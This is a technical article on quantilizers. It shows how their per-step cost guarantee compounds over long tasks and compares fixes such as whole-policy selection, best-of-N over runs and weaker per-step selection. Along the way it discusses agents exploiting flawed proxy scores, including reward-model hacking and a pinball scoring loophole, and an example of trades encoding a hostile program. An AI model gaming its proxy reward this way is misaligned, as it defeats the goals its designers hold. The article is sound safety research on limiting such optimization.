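# How to keep mild optimization safe over long tasks: policy-level quantilization, episode budgets, cumulative limits and weaker selection at each step

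## The cost guarantee and how it weakens over many steps

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks at random from the better options among those a trusted person or system might plausibly have chosen, rather than taking the single highest-scoring option as an ordinary optimizer does. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. It responds to an old problem, which is that the score engineers write down leaves out some of what they care about, and an agent that maximizes the score tends to wreck whatever it omits. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a stock-trading system that makes money without regard for whether it crashes the market. Researchers often describe such failures as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation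 that optimizing a stand-in for a goal can lead away from the goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still cites quantilizers as an alternative to maximizing agents.

The design is unusual in having a theorem that a quantilizer's expected harm cannot exceed a known multiple of the trusted policy's, whatever the harm consists of. But the theorem applies to a single choice, and most useful work requires a long series of them. Over a hundred choices, the multiple can grow so large that the theorem no longer rules out any level of harm.

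### A single choice

The *base policy* is the trusted way of acting, usually human behaviour or an imitation of it. The probability that it takes option a is p(a). The *proxy utility* u(a) is the imperfect score the agent has to raise. The *cost function* c(a) measures the harm the proxy utility leaves out. It is never negative, and the agent has no access to this function.

A *q-quantilizer* ranks options by proxy utility and selects from the top until the selected options hold a fraction q of the base policy's probability. The agent then draws from the base policy restricted to those options. It chooses each selected option a with probability π(a) = p(a)/q, where p(a) is the option's probability under the base policy, and never chooses the others. (An option that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is less than p(a)/q.) With q = 1, the agent imitates the base policy.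 As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an optimizer over everything the base policy might do. Because q is a share of base probability and not of the number of options, a thousand trivial variants of one dangerous plan count only for their total probability under the base policy, so an agent gains nothing by inventing them.

A quantilizer can work without listing every option. A comment in *explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes the obvious method, which is to train a model to imitate trusted behaviour, sample from it, score the samples, and reject any that fall outside the best fraction q. At q = 0.001, this takes about 1,000 samples for each one accepted. Another commenter thought such an agent would be easy to build from a language model but probably too weak to be very useful. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an overview page last edited in December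 2024, treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

The guarantee itself takes one line. Call π(a)/p(a) the *likelihood ratio* of an option: the factor by which the agent multiplies the base policy's probability of taking it. For a q-quantilizer this ratio is never above 1/q, so for any non-negative c,

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base policy's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the base policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is nonnegative, so the agent doesn't need to know c.

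Taylor also proved that no agent with the same cost guarantee achieves higher expected proxy utility than a quantilizer. Any agent with this guarantee must keep the likelihood ratio π(b)/p(b) at or below 1/q for every option b. If the ratio exceeded 1/q for some b, then a cost function equal to 1/p(b) at b and zero elsewhere would violate the guarantee, because its expected value would be 1 under the base policy and π(b)/p(b) under the agent. The guarantee and the ratio bound are therefore equivalent, and the remaining step is to show that a quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under that bound.

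Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probabilities, π(a) those of any other agent within the bound, and m the proxy utility at the quantilizer's cut-off. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the quantilizer's advantage in expected proxy utility equals

Σ (Q(a) − π(a))(u(a) − m).

Above the cut-off, Q(a) equals its limit p(a)/q, so both brackets are non-negative. Below it, Q(a) is zero and neither bracket is positive. At the cut-off, the second bracket is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so no agent within the bound beats the quantilizer.

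This is why the guarantee does not improve if the agent skips the extreme top and draws from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile, as is often suggested. That band also holds a tenth of the base probability, so its worst-case factor is also 10, and its actions score lower. Skipping the top helps only if the designer has reason to think the harm is concentrated there, and the theorem assumes no such knowledge.

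The guarantee weakens if some hidden costs are negative, meaning that the base policy also does some good that the proxy utility misses. Carey (2019) analyzed this case in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* If the hidden benefit of an option can be as large as b, and the base policy's expected hidden loss is at most k, then a q-quantilizer's expected hidden loss can reach k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the ceiling is 10 when there are no hidden benefits and 19 when they can be as large as 1. The ceiling rises because the base policy may offset rare harms with frequent unrecorded benefits, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation keeps the guarantee. Carey also points out that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations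 has no such guarantee when the options form a continuum, because it settles on one option and the likelihood ratio there is infinite.

### Two games

Taylor's 2015 example shows the problem with repetition in a minimal case. An agent plays two independent games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its payoff. The base policy picks uniformly at random, so the two numbers form a random point in the unit square, and their total averages 1.

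The agent can quantilize at 12.5% in each game separately. It then names a number between 0.875 and 1 both times, so its pair of plays falls in a small square in the top corner. The base policy lands in that square with probability 0.125 × 0.125 = 1/64, while the agent always lands there. If all the hidden cost lies in that square, the agent incurs 64 times the base policy's expected cost, although each of its two choices stayed within a factor of 8.

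The alternative is to quantilize the pair. The best eighth of all pairs, ranked by total payoff, are those whose payoffs sum to at least 1.5. They form a triangle of area 1/8 that contains the small square. An agent that draws uniformly from the triangle lands in the square with probability 1/8, which is 8 times the base policy's 1/64 and the most the theorem allows.

The joint quantilizer is safer but earns less on average, about 1.67 compared with 1.875 for the separate ones. However, this comparison gives them different allowances. If the joint quantilizer is allowed the factor of 64 that the separate ones in fact use, it draws from the best 1/64 of pairs and earns about 1.88. Quantilizing each game separately therefore earns slightly less for the same risk, because it requires both numbers to be high when only the sum matters.

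### Many steps

A *run* is one complete sequence of actions and observations, and the *horizon* T is its number of steps. To get the probability of a run, we multiply the probability of each action under the policy by the probability of each response from the environment. The environment's probabilities are the same for the agent and the base policy, so they cancel when we divide the run's probability under the agent by its probability under the base policy. The result is the product of the per-step likelihood ratios. If each of these is at most 1/q, the run's ratio is at most (1/q)^T, and the agent's expected cost is at most (1/q)^T times the base policy's.

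For an agent that quantilizes at every step, this ceiling is exact. Leaving aside options that straddle a cut-off, each action the agent takes has a likelihood ratio of 1/q, so every run it can produce has a ratio of (1/q)^T. The base policy produces such runs with a total probability of only q^T. A long record of safe conduct by the base policy is therefore no evidence about the agent, since hardly any of that record resembles what the agent does.

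The same product appears in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. To estimate how a new policy would perform from data that an old one collected, researchers weight each recorded run by its likelihood ratio. The per-step variances multiply, and *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the result the "curse of horizon". *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) also notes that the weighted estimate is right on average, but the variance of the weights may grow exponentially with the length of the task. For the step-by-step quantilizer, the weights are either zero or (1/q)^T, and their variance is (1/q)^T − 1. The growth of (1/q)^T therefore ruins both the cost guarantee and any attempt to check the agent against old records before letting it act.

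Taylor gave a deliberately extreme example of a cost that depends on the whole run. A trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base policy is a coin toss. Another computer records each decision as a bit and, after a million bits, runs the file as a program. The right sequence of trades could encode a hostile AI. Each decision in that sequence has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, but the whole sequence has a ratio of 2 to the power of a million. Taylor thought that quantilizing each decision independently would not produce this outcome, and intuitively found the method not dangerous in most cases. But the example shows that a limit on each step does not rule the outcome out, so a guarantee requires either an assumption about the cost or a limit on the run as a whole.

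### Maximum ratio and average ratio

The quantilizer's guarantee rests on the maximum likelihood ratio. Much of machine learning measures the distance between two policies by an average instead, the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a)).

The KL divergence is the mean, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Its unit is the *nat* if the logarithm is natural. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a KL penalty that ties a model to its base policy as the standard safeguard when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, so the KL divergence is the quantity developers are most likely to have at hand.

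KL divergence and the maximum log ratio are equal for a quantilizer with no option straddling its cut-off. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) treat both as members of one family of divergences, with KL at order 1 and the logarithm of the maximum ratio at order infinity. When one distribution is another restricted to a set, every divergence in the family equals minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the original distribution. For this quantilizer that probability is q, so both measures equal ln(1/q), or 6.9 nats when q = 0.001. Logarithms also turn the product over steps into a sum. As Cohen and colleagues note, the KL divergence over an agent's whole lifetime equals the expected sum of its per-step divergences.

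For other agents, the average can be small while the maximum is very large. Suppose an agent follows the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular option, which the base policy takes once in a trillion times. Its KL divergence is about 0.22 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have q near 0.8 and a worst-case cost factor of about 1.25, but this agent's factor is about 10 billion, because that one option could be the only one with any cost.

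The gap also matters for training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under KL regularization while doing no more real good than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the result is mainly a warning about later systems.

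### A task of 100 steps

As a simple example, take a task with 100 steps. At each step, the base policy independently draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, which is the proxy payoff for that step. The hidden cost may be any non-negative function of the whole sequence. The designers will accept a cost factor of 1,000 for the run, so if the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, they will tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance from the agent.

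The base policy earns 50 on average, and no agent can earn more than 100. If the designers overlook the effect of repetition, they might apply the permitted factor of 1,000 to each step by quantilizing at q = 0.001. The agent then draws every number between 0.999 and 1 and earns 99.95 on average, 49.95 more than the base policy. The first step alone uses up the factor allowed for the whole run, and after 100 steps the worst-case factor is 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰.

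| q at each step | Average total over 100 steps | Cost factor after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| 0.125 | 93.75 | 8 | 64 | about 10⁹ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |

Milder selection delays the problem only briefly. An agent that just discards the worse half of its options at each step exceeds the permitted factor at the tenth step.

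The factor of 10³⁰⁰ is an upper limit on how much the agent could increase expected harm over the base policy, not a forecast. To reach it, all the harm would have to come from runs in which all 100 numbers exceed 0.999, as with a machine that fails only when every setting is at its extreme for the whole shift. The base policy would trigger that failure with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰, effectively never, while the agent would trigger it every time. Such a failure may not exist. But the bound is informative only if the base policy's risk is below about 10⁻³⁰⁰, and no amount of observation could establish that. A factor of 10³⁰⁰ corresponds to about 691 nats, compared with 6.9 for the permitted factor of 1,000.

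The value of a remedy depends on which costs it still bounds, how much performance it gives up, and whether anyone can compute it. The unrepaired agent does well on performance and computation. It falls 0.05 short of the maximum payoff and needs only about 1,000 samples from the base policy per step, or about 100,000 for the run. Its cost bound keeps the factor of 1,000 when the harm is a sum of separate harms at each step, because repetition doesn't weaken the bound in that case. It has no useful bound on a harm that depends on the run as a whole.

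## Selecting among whole policies instead of single actions

The most direct fix is for the agent to select only once. At the start of the task, it chooses among complete policies, then follows its choice until the end. A *policy* specifies an action for every situation that could arise, so the agent can still react to events. Taylor's theorem applies to any set of options, including policies for a task of a million steps.

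### One draw for the whole task

The procedure starts from a base distribution over policies, such as the ways different trusted operators would handle the task. The agent ranks the policies by expected proxy utility, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it to the end.

Let μ(f) be the base probability of policy f, and P(r | f) the probability that following f produces the run r. The agent follows f with probability at most μ(f)/q. After that choice, events unfold just as they would for a trusted operator who followed f. The agent's probability of producing r is therefore at most

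Σ (μ(f)/q) P(r | f) = (1/q) Σ μ(f) P(r | f),

where both sums run over all policies. The right side is 1/q times the base probability of the same run, and the horizon T appears nowhere in it. The agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's for any non-negative cost function, even if the harm comes only from a particular combination of actions. In Taylor's trading example, where a million coin-toss trades could spell out a hostile program, a factor of 1,000 raises the probability of one exact sequence from 2^−1,000,000 to about 2^−999,990.

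The bound holds only if the agent keeps the policy it first drew. If it ranks all the ways of continuing halfway through the task and draws again from the best fraction q, the ratio for the whole run can reach 1/q², because each draw can multiply a run's probability by up to 1/q. An agent that draws again at every step is a step-by-step quantilizer. An agent that keeps its original policy can use what it learns during the task only in the ways that policy already provided for. Designers will therefore be tempted to allow a second draw, since by halfway the agent often knows more about which policies score well.

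In the 100-step task the environment never responds, so a policy is just a list of 100 numbers. The totals of random lists have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. With q = 0.001, the agent draws from the lists that total at least 58.9 and earns 59.7 on average, about 9.7 more than the base policy. The unrepaired agent gains 49.95, but its worst-case cost factor is 10³⁰⁰ instead of 1,000. Selecting among whole policies hardly changes the agent's behaviour at any single step. Numbers near 1 become about 1.7 times as likely as under the base policy, and numbers near 0 about half as likely. If the agent drew again after 50 steps, from the best thousandth of continuations, it would gain about 11.7, and its cost factor would rise to a million.

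For a fixed factor, the gain grows only with the square root of the horizon. If the task had 10,000 steps, the same agent would gain about 97 over a base of 5,000, or less than 0.01 per step.

### Best-of-N over simulated runs

An agent can't list every policy for a long task, but it can sample runs. In *best-of-N* sampling, the agent simulates N complete runs from the base policy, scores them, and carries out the one with the highest score. A run with base probability p(r) appears N × p(r) times among the samples on average. Since the agent can only choose a run that was sampled, it chooses that run with probability at most N × p(r), so the likelihood ratio is never above N.

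Best-of-1,000 therefore meets the limit of 1,000. In the 100-step task it gains about 9.3, slightly less than the quantilizer's 9.7, because it applies the full factor only to the very best runs. If the agent instead generates 10,000 runs and picks at random from the best ten, the gain comes within about 0.05 of the quantilizer's. Each sample then has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the ratio still cannot exceed 1,000. With this version, the designers also don't have to estimate the cut-off. If they guessed a cut-off that admitted only 0.0005 of the base probability instead of 0.001, the real factor would be 2,000.

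Best-of-N looks slightly milder than a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio when measured by KL divergence, which is an average. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-N's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 1,000, this bound is 5.9 nats, compared with 6.9 for the quantilizer.

This requires no more sampling than before. A thousand runs of 100 steps take 100,000 draws from the base policy, the same number as the unrepaired agent needs. But the agent now has to see how complete runs turn out before it acts.

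A language model that answers a single prompt meets this requirement easily, because its whole run is the text it writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies often use techniques related to best-of-N in the "Pro" tiers of their chat models. A robot or a trading system needs a simulator, and it can't just copy the actions from the best simulated run. A driver who repeated the steering movements of a simulated trip would not respond to the actual traffic. The factor of N would still hold relative to other people driving blind, but not relative to a trusted driver who watches the road. To keep the bound, the agent has to sample N policies, simulate each one many times to estimate its average score, and then follow the policy with the highest estimate in the real world. Errors in the simulator then reduce performance without weakening the bound, because the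 chosen policy is still one of N draws from the base distribution.

The number of samples becomes a serious obstacle when designers want a fixed improvement per step. *Soft Best-of-n* finds that when a sequence's score is an average over independent steps, much as in the 100-step task, the number of samples needed to select among whole sequences grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use the same scaling for sequences in which each token depends on recent ones. To allow a divergence of δ nats per token over m tokens, best-of-n takes n = exp(mδ) samples.

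Selecting at each step requires far less sampling, but it brings back the original problem. In the 100-step task, an agent that draws two numbers at each step and keeps the larger one averages 66.7 after only 200 draws. An agent that selects among whole runs would need hundreds of millions of runs to match that average. Its cost factor would also be in the hundreds of millions, but the step-by-step agent's can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

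A bounded ratio doesn't stop the agent from exploiting errors in its score. Ichihara (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, describes how best-of-N can hack an imperfect reward model, and analyzes variants that add a regularization term to the score. Adding such a term amounts to preparing for the worst case among a set of possible reward errors. How much selection helps depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on how the true goal's value changes as an agent uses a proxy to select an ever smaller top fraction. If the true goal has heavier tails than the proxy's error, stronger selection remains useful. As the error's tails become heavier, selection first stops helping and then lowers the true goal's value. Designers who can tolerate a higher bound on the ratio may therefore still have no reason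 to use it.

### Choosing one step at a time

An agent can follow a quantilized distribution over runs by choosing its actions one at a time, provided it can estimate how likely each action is to lead to a top-scoring run.

Let h be the probability that the base policy, continuing from the present point, will end in the best fraction q of runs. At the start, h = q. At each step the agent multiplies the base probability of every action by h after the action, and divides by h before it. These weighted probabilities add up to 1, because h before the action is the average of h over the actions the base policy might take. The likelihood ratio of each step is thus

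h after the action / h before the action.

When we multiply the ratios along a run, each intermediate value of h appears in one numerator and one denominator and cancels, leaving the last value divided by the first. In a successful run the last value is 1 and the first is q, so the product is 1/q regardless of the number of steps. The agent never produces an unsuccessful run, because it gives no weight to actions with h = 0.

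Suppose the numbers in the 100-step task total 30 after 50 steps. The base policy would then reach the cut-off of 58.9 about 2.8% of the time. The agent was about 28 times as likely as the base policy to get to this position (0.028/0.001), and it must now make success about 35 times as likely, for a product of about 1,000. If the total is only 25, the base policy's chance of success is about one in 200,000, so the agent must make success about 200,000 times as likely. But it was about 200 times less likely than the base policy to get to this position, so the product is again about 1,000.

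Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a similar result for the distribution that earns the most reward under a limit on KL divergence. Sequences can also be sampled from this distribution one token at a time. Each token's probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor for its own reward and by a ratio of two quantities that summarize the rewards still to come. These quantities cancel in the same way.

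*Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), a project proposal for the AI Safety Camp programme for new researchers, describes how an agent might learn the weights. Kolb starts from soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning method that estimates the logarithm of such weights from experience. The standard version doesn't need to track past rewards, but a quantilizer's chance of reaching a cut-off depends on how much reward it has already earned, so Kolb adds the running total to the agent's description of its situation. He also replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, because a score that jumps from zero to one gives a learning algorithm little guidance. The curve can become steeper during training until it approximates the cut-off. In practice this means capping the total reward, so that the agent gets little extra credit for exceeding the cut-off.

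Learned weights bring back some of the multiplication, because the cancellation is exact only if the estimate of h at each point equals the average of the estimates one action later. If the estimate exceeds this average by 5% at every intermediate step, the errors compound over 100 steps to a factor of about 125, which raises the limit from 1,000 to about 125,000. Whole-run sampling avoids this problem because its bound depends on the number of samples, not on the accuracy of any estimate.

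### Bad luck

Kolb also explains why step-by-step sampling goes wrong when the environment is random. The weights are calculated as if the agent controlled the entire run. If chance decides part of it, the agent still aims for the same cut-off after a setback and has to select much harder to reach it.

An example shows how the bound fails. A fair coin adds 0.1 to the payoff if it lands heads and nothing if tails. The agent sees the result and then picks a number between 0 and 1, which is added to the payoff. The base policy picks this number uniformly at random. With q = 0.1, the best tenth of base runs are those that earn at least 0.95. The base policy reaches that payoff 15% of the time after heads and 5% after tails, which averages 10%.

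An agent that follows the weights always reaches 0.95. Its likelihood ratio is 1/0.15, or 6.7, after heads and 1/0.05, or 20, after tails. If all the harm lies in runs where the coin lands tails and the number exceeds 0.95, the agent's expected harm is 20 times the base policy's, although q = 0.1 was supposed to limit it to 10 times. With a bonus of 0.19 instead of 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.995 and the ratio after tails is 200. With a bonus of 0.2, the probability of reaching the cut-off after tails is zero, and the rule no longer determines how to act.

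In general, the ratio of a successful run is 1/q times the product, over all random events, of h before the event divided by h after it. When the agent's own choices could lead to a bad position, its low probability of making them offsets the stronger selection that follows, but nothing offsets that selection when a random event causes the bad position. Repeated bad luck can therefore multiply the ratio many times over, which is the problem that run-level selection was meant to remove.

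The agent's attitude to risk also becomes erratic, since it favours gambles that might carry it over the cut-off when it is behind but avoids risks that could drop it below when it is ahead. Kolb notes that a quantilizing version of soft Q-learning would inherit the original's adjustment to prevent risk-seeking, but he thinks the changed objective would ideally need further, more complicated adjustments.

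### What the trusted policy would have done

Selecting among policies avoids this difficulty because a policy's average score already includes the effects of good and bad luck. But Kolb judged it infeasible to break the policy-level procedure down into separate distributions for individual actions. The procedure also requires a distribution over policies, which no record of behaviour determines.

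In the coin example, suppose one operator, Anna, thinks of a random number before the toss and uses it whichever way the coin lands. Another, Ben, thinks of one number for heads and a separate one for tails. With either operator, an observer sees a uniformly random number whether the coin lands heads or tails. The observer can't tell the operators apart, however many tosses they record, because each toss reveals only what the operator did, not what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

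A quantilizer treats them differently. Each of Anna's policies is a single number, and the best tenth are the numbers above 0.9. The agent then picks 0.95 on average, with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each of Ben's policies is a pair of numbers, and the best tenth are the pairs that total at least 1.55. The agent then picks only 0.85 on average, and no run becomes more than 4.5 times as likely as before, because part of the selection goes into a number the agent never uses.

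The loss grows with the number of situations a policy has to cover. Suppose that at each step of the 100-step task, the agent first receives one of 100 equally likely messages, which don't affect the payoff. If the base distribution draws an independent number for each message at each step, the spread of the policies' average scores shrinks by a factor of ten. The gain from choosing from the best thousandth then falls from 9.7 to about 0.97, while the guarantee's factor stays at 1,000.

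Designers who work with a computer model can choose the distribution over policies. Once they fix the model's random seed, it becomes a policy, and the way the program maps seeds to actions determines how its responses in different situations are correlated. Any mapping that reproduces the trusted behaviour keeps the bound, so designers can look for the one that performs best. With human operators, they can only guess at the correlations, or treat each operator as one option and select among people. Vanessa Kosoy's algorithm for finite decision processes instead uses the time that the agent spends in each state.

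### A ceiling on success

A bound that covers every cost function also limits success, because the mathematics cannot distinguish a rare success from a rare disaster. If we let c equal 1 for runs that succeed and 0 for all others, the guarantee becomes

agent's probability of success ≤ (1/q) × base policy's probability of success.

Suppose the base policy gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. An agent with a factor of 1,000 can succeed at most 2.7% of the time, however intelligent it is. To succeed every time, it would need a factor of about 38,000.

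Small differences in the base policy's reliability change the ceiling a lot. With 92% success per step the ceiling rises to 24%, and from about 93.3% it no longer constrains the agent. In a task of 1,000 steps, the base policy would have to get 99.3% of its steps right to reach that point. These figures assume that any mistake makes the whole run fail. A base policy that notices and corrects its errors can complete the task much more often than its per-step success rate suggests.

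The ceiling applies to any agent whose likelihood ratio for whole runs stays below 1/q, so dividing the factor differently among the steps can't raise it. In this example, an agent could succeed every time by leaving out the 10% of actions that are mistakes, which requires a ratio of only 1.11 per step. This makes successful runs 38,000 times as likely, though a designer would probably consider the agent cautious. Because the harmful runs are unknown, the theorem has to cover the case in which they are the successful ones.

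### A limit of ten bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they amount to ordinary optimizers with a restricted output. According to this objection, a quantilizer performs as well as an optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits, apart from a constant number of extra bits. If 1/q is 1,000, the limit is about ten bits.

The argument is that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to short outputs can each roughly match the other. If the base distribution gives every n-bit description a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well as an optimizer that finds the best strategy it can describe in n bits. Conversely, in a fixed list of strategies sampled from the base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ entries belongs to the best 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies. The position of the first such entry probably takes only about n bits to write down, so an optimizer with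 little more than n bits can point to it. On this view, quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of controlling a powerful AI system by restricting what it can output, and anyone who found that idea inadequate should reject quantilizers too.

For example, best-of-N sampling with 1,000 samples uses about ten bits to choose one. But the equivalence is weaker than it sounds, because using ten bits to pick among 1,000 plans a trusted person might have made is different from sending ten bits to a machine that will run them as a program. The first direction of the argument assumes a base distribution that favours whatever has a short description. A distribution of human behaviour need not do that, and it may give almost no probability to a short program that would do great damage. Defenders of quantilizers accept that the method is only as safe and capable as its base distribution.

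Methods that perform equally well can also differ in risk. If a bounded optimizer works from a fixed list and a harmful plan near the top has the highest score, it picks that plan every time, while a quantilizer picks it with at most 1/q times its base probability. Best-of-N gives similar protection only because it draws a new list for each task.

Another reply in the forum discussion compared a quantilizer that selects from the best quarter of human attempts at a task with a person whose random choices come from two bits supplied by a superintelligence. The two have the same output, but the second includes a superintelligence, which might find other ways to affect the world, such as exploiting the hardware it runs on. The theorem doesn't cover those effects because it applies only to the choice of option.

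Whole-run selection limits the total bits of selection an agent applies over a long task. The unrepaired agent in the 100-step task makes a ten-bit choice at every step, which adds up to about 1,000 bits, enough to write a short program, while the whole-run quantilizer makes one ten-bit choice for the entire task.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea that a weak optimizer can be useful where a strong one is dangerous. The paper measures in bits how much the proxy reward reveals about the true reward, not how much the agent can output. It argues that unless the number of bits is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy will cause a catastrophe and would do better to ignore the proxy. But with even a modest number of bits, an agent of sufficiently limited capability can do better than the best policy that ignores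 the proxy. The result concerns softly constrained optimization in general and gives no value for q.

### Carey's experiments and later tests

Few experiments have tested quantilizers, and the main ones are several years old. In 2019, Carey tested the method on three tasks in which the score he gave the agent, the proxy, differed from the one he cared about. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, the proxy was how far right the car was. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, it was how far the robot leaned forward. In Video Pinball, it was the game score, and Carey counted it against the agent if the ball stayed trapped between two bumpers, a known way to collect points indefinitely.

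Carey selected whole runs instead of single actions. He ranked complete human demonstrations by their total proxy reward, kept the best fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate the actions in them. He had 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to train another agent to maximize the proxy reward.

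On all three tasks, the maximizing agents achieved high proxy scores but poor true performance, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too favourable. The results don't follow the theory either, since Video Pinball was the only task where the cost guarantee applied.

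Carey pointed out that his agents had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated a quantilizer. The best 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. A network that imitates the actions in successful runs also learns roughly the step-by-step weights that Kolb described. Unless it receives the running total as input, the ratios don't cancel exactly, and where luck contributed to the best demonstrations, the network learns to act as if the same luck will recur. The experiments therefore show that selecting good demonstrations can reduce the exploitation of a faulty score, but they don't test the 1/q bound.

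There seems to be no published test of a quantilizer on a multi-step task from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is on best-of-N for language models. Ichihara compared regularized variants of it on AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf, two collections of prompts and human preferences, but those experiments cover only single responses, without an environment that reacts to them. Kolb planned to use ordinary reinforcement learning tasks with deliberate loopholes in the reward, and small language models trained against an imperfect reward model. The minimum version of his project would have tested only the capped total reward, with the further corrections for random environments as an optional extension.

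## Selecting less at each step as the task gets longer

Whole-run selection keeps the cost factor fixed, but the agent has to know how complete runs turn out before it acts. A simpler fix is to keep the step-by-step quantilizer but have it select less strongly at each step as the task gets longer, so that the combined selection stays within the permitted factor.

### The rule

Suppose that at step t the agent draws from the best fraction qₜ of the base policy's actions. Its likelihood ratio at that step is at most 1/qₜ, so the ratio for the whole run is at most

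(1/q₁) × (1/q₂) × … × (1/q_T).

The designers need this product to stay at or below 1/q. If they treat all steps alike, each fraction has to be at least q^(1/T). For a factor of 1,000 over 100 steps, that is 0.933, so the agent may discard only the worst 6.7% of base behaviour at each step. Discarding that much gives a ratio of about 1.07 per step and 1,000 for the run.

Selecting less at each step preserves the full guarantee. No run becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, so the agent's expected cost is at most 1,000 times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function, including one that penalizes a single combination of 100 actions. The bound holds despite random events because the agent selects by the same amount whether its luck has been good or bad.

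The agent also doesn't need to simulate complete runs. It needs samples of what the base policy might do next and a score for ranking them, which can be the immediate payoff or an estimate of long-term value. A bad score makes the selection less useful, but the bound still holds.

An error in the cut-off does more damage, because it recurs at every step. If the agent keeps 92% of base behaviour when it should keep 93.3%, its factor for the run rises from 1,000 to about 4,200. Designers can avoid estimating a cut-off by having the agent draw 15 candidate actions, discard the worst and pick one of the other 14 at random. Each candidate has at most a 1/14 chance of selection, so the ratio is at most 15/14 per step and about 992 over 100 steps. This takes 1,500 draws from the base policy, compared with 100,000 for the unrepaired agent.

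### A ceiling on the gain

In the 100-step task, discarding the worst 6.7% of numbers at each step raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.533. This adds about 3.3 to the total over the run, whereas whole-run selection adds 9.7 with the same cost factor.

A longer task hardly helps. With the base policy's uniform draws, keeping the best fraction qₜ raises the average by (1 − qₜ)/2, so the total gain is

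T × (1 − q^(1/T))/2.

This is always less than ln(1/q)/2, because 1 − e^(−x) is less than x for any positive x. For a factor of 1,000, the bound is 3.45. Each extra step gives the agent another chance to select but forces it to select less at every other step, and the two effects almost cancel.

| Steps in the task | Fraction kept at each step | Gain from selecting at each step | Gain from selecting among whole runs |
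|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 3.34 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 3.44 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.45 | 97 |

Selecting less at each step can leave very little improvement, as in Taylor's trading system with its million coin-toss trades. If the limit for the whole series is a factor of 1,000, the agent can make the better trade with probability 0.5000035 instead of 0.5, which adds fewer than four better trades in the million on average. Selecting among whole series with the same factor would add almost 1,700.

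Every run that either agent produces is exactly 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, so slack in the bound doesn't explain the difference. Both agents keep a thousandth of the base policy's runs, but they keep different ones. The shrinking agent rejects any run that contains even one number below 0.067. It would reject a run with 99 numbers at 0.95 and one at 0.05, which totals 94.1, and accept a run in which every number is 0.1, which totals 10. Every run of the whole-run quantilizer totals at least 58.9, but only about 2% of the shrinking agent's runs do.

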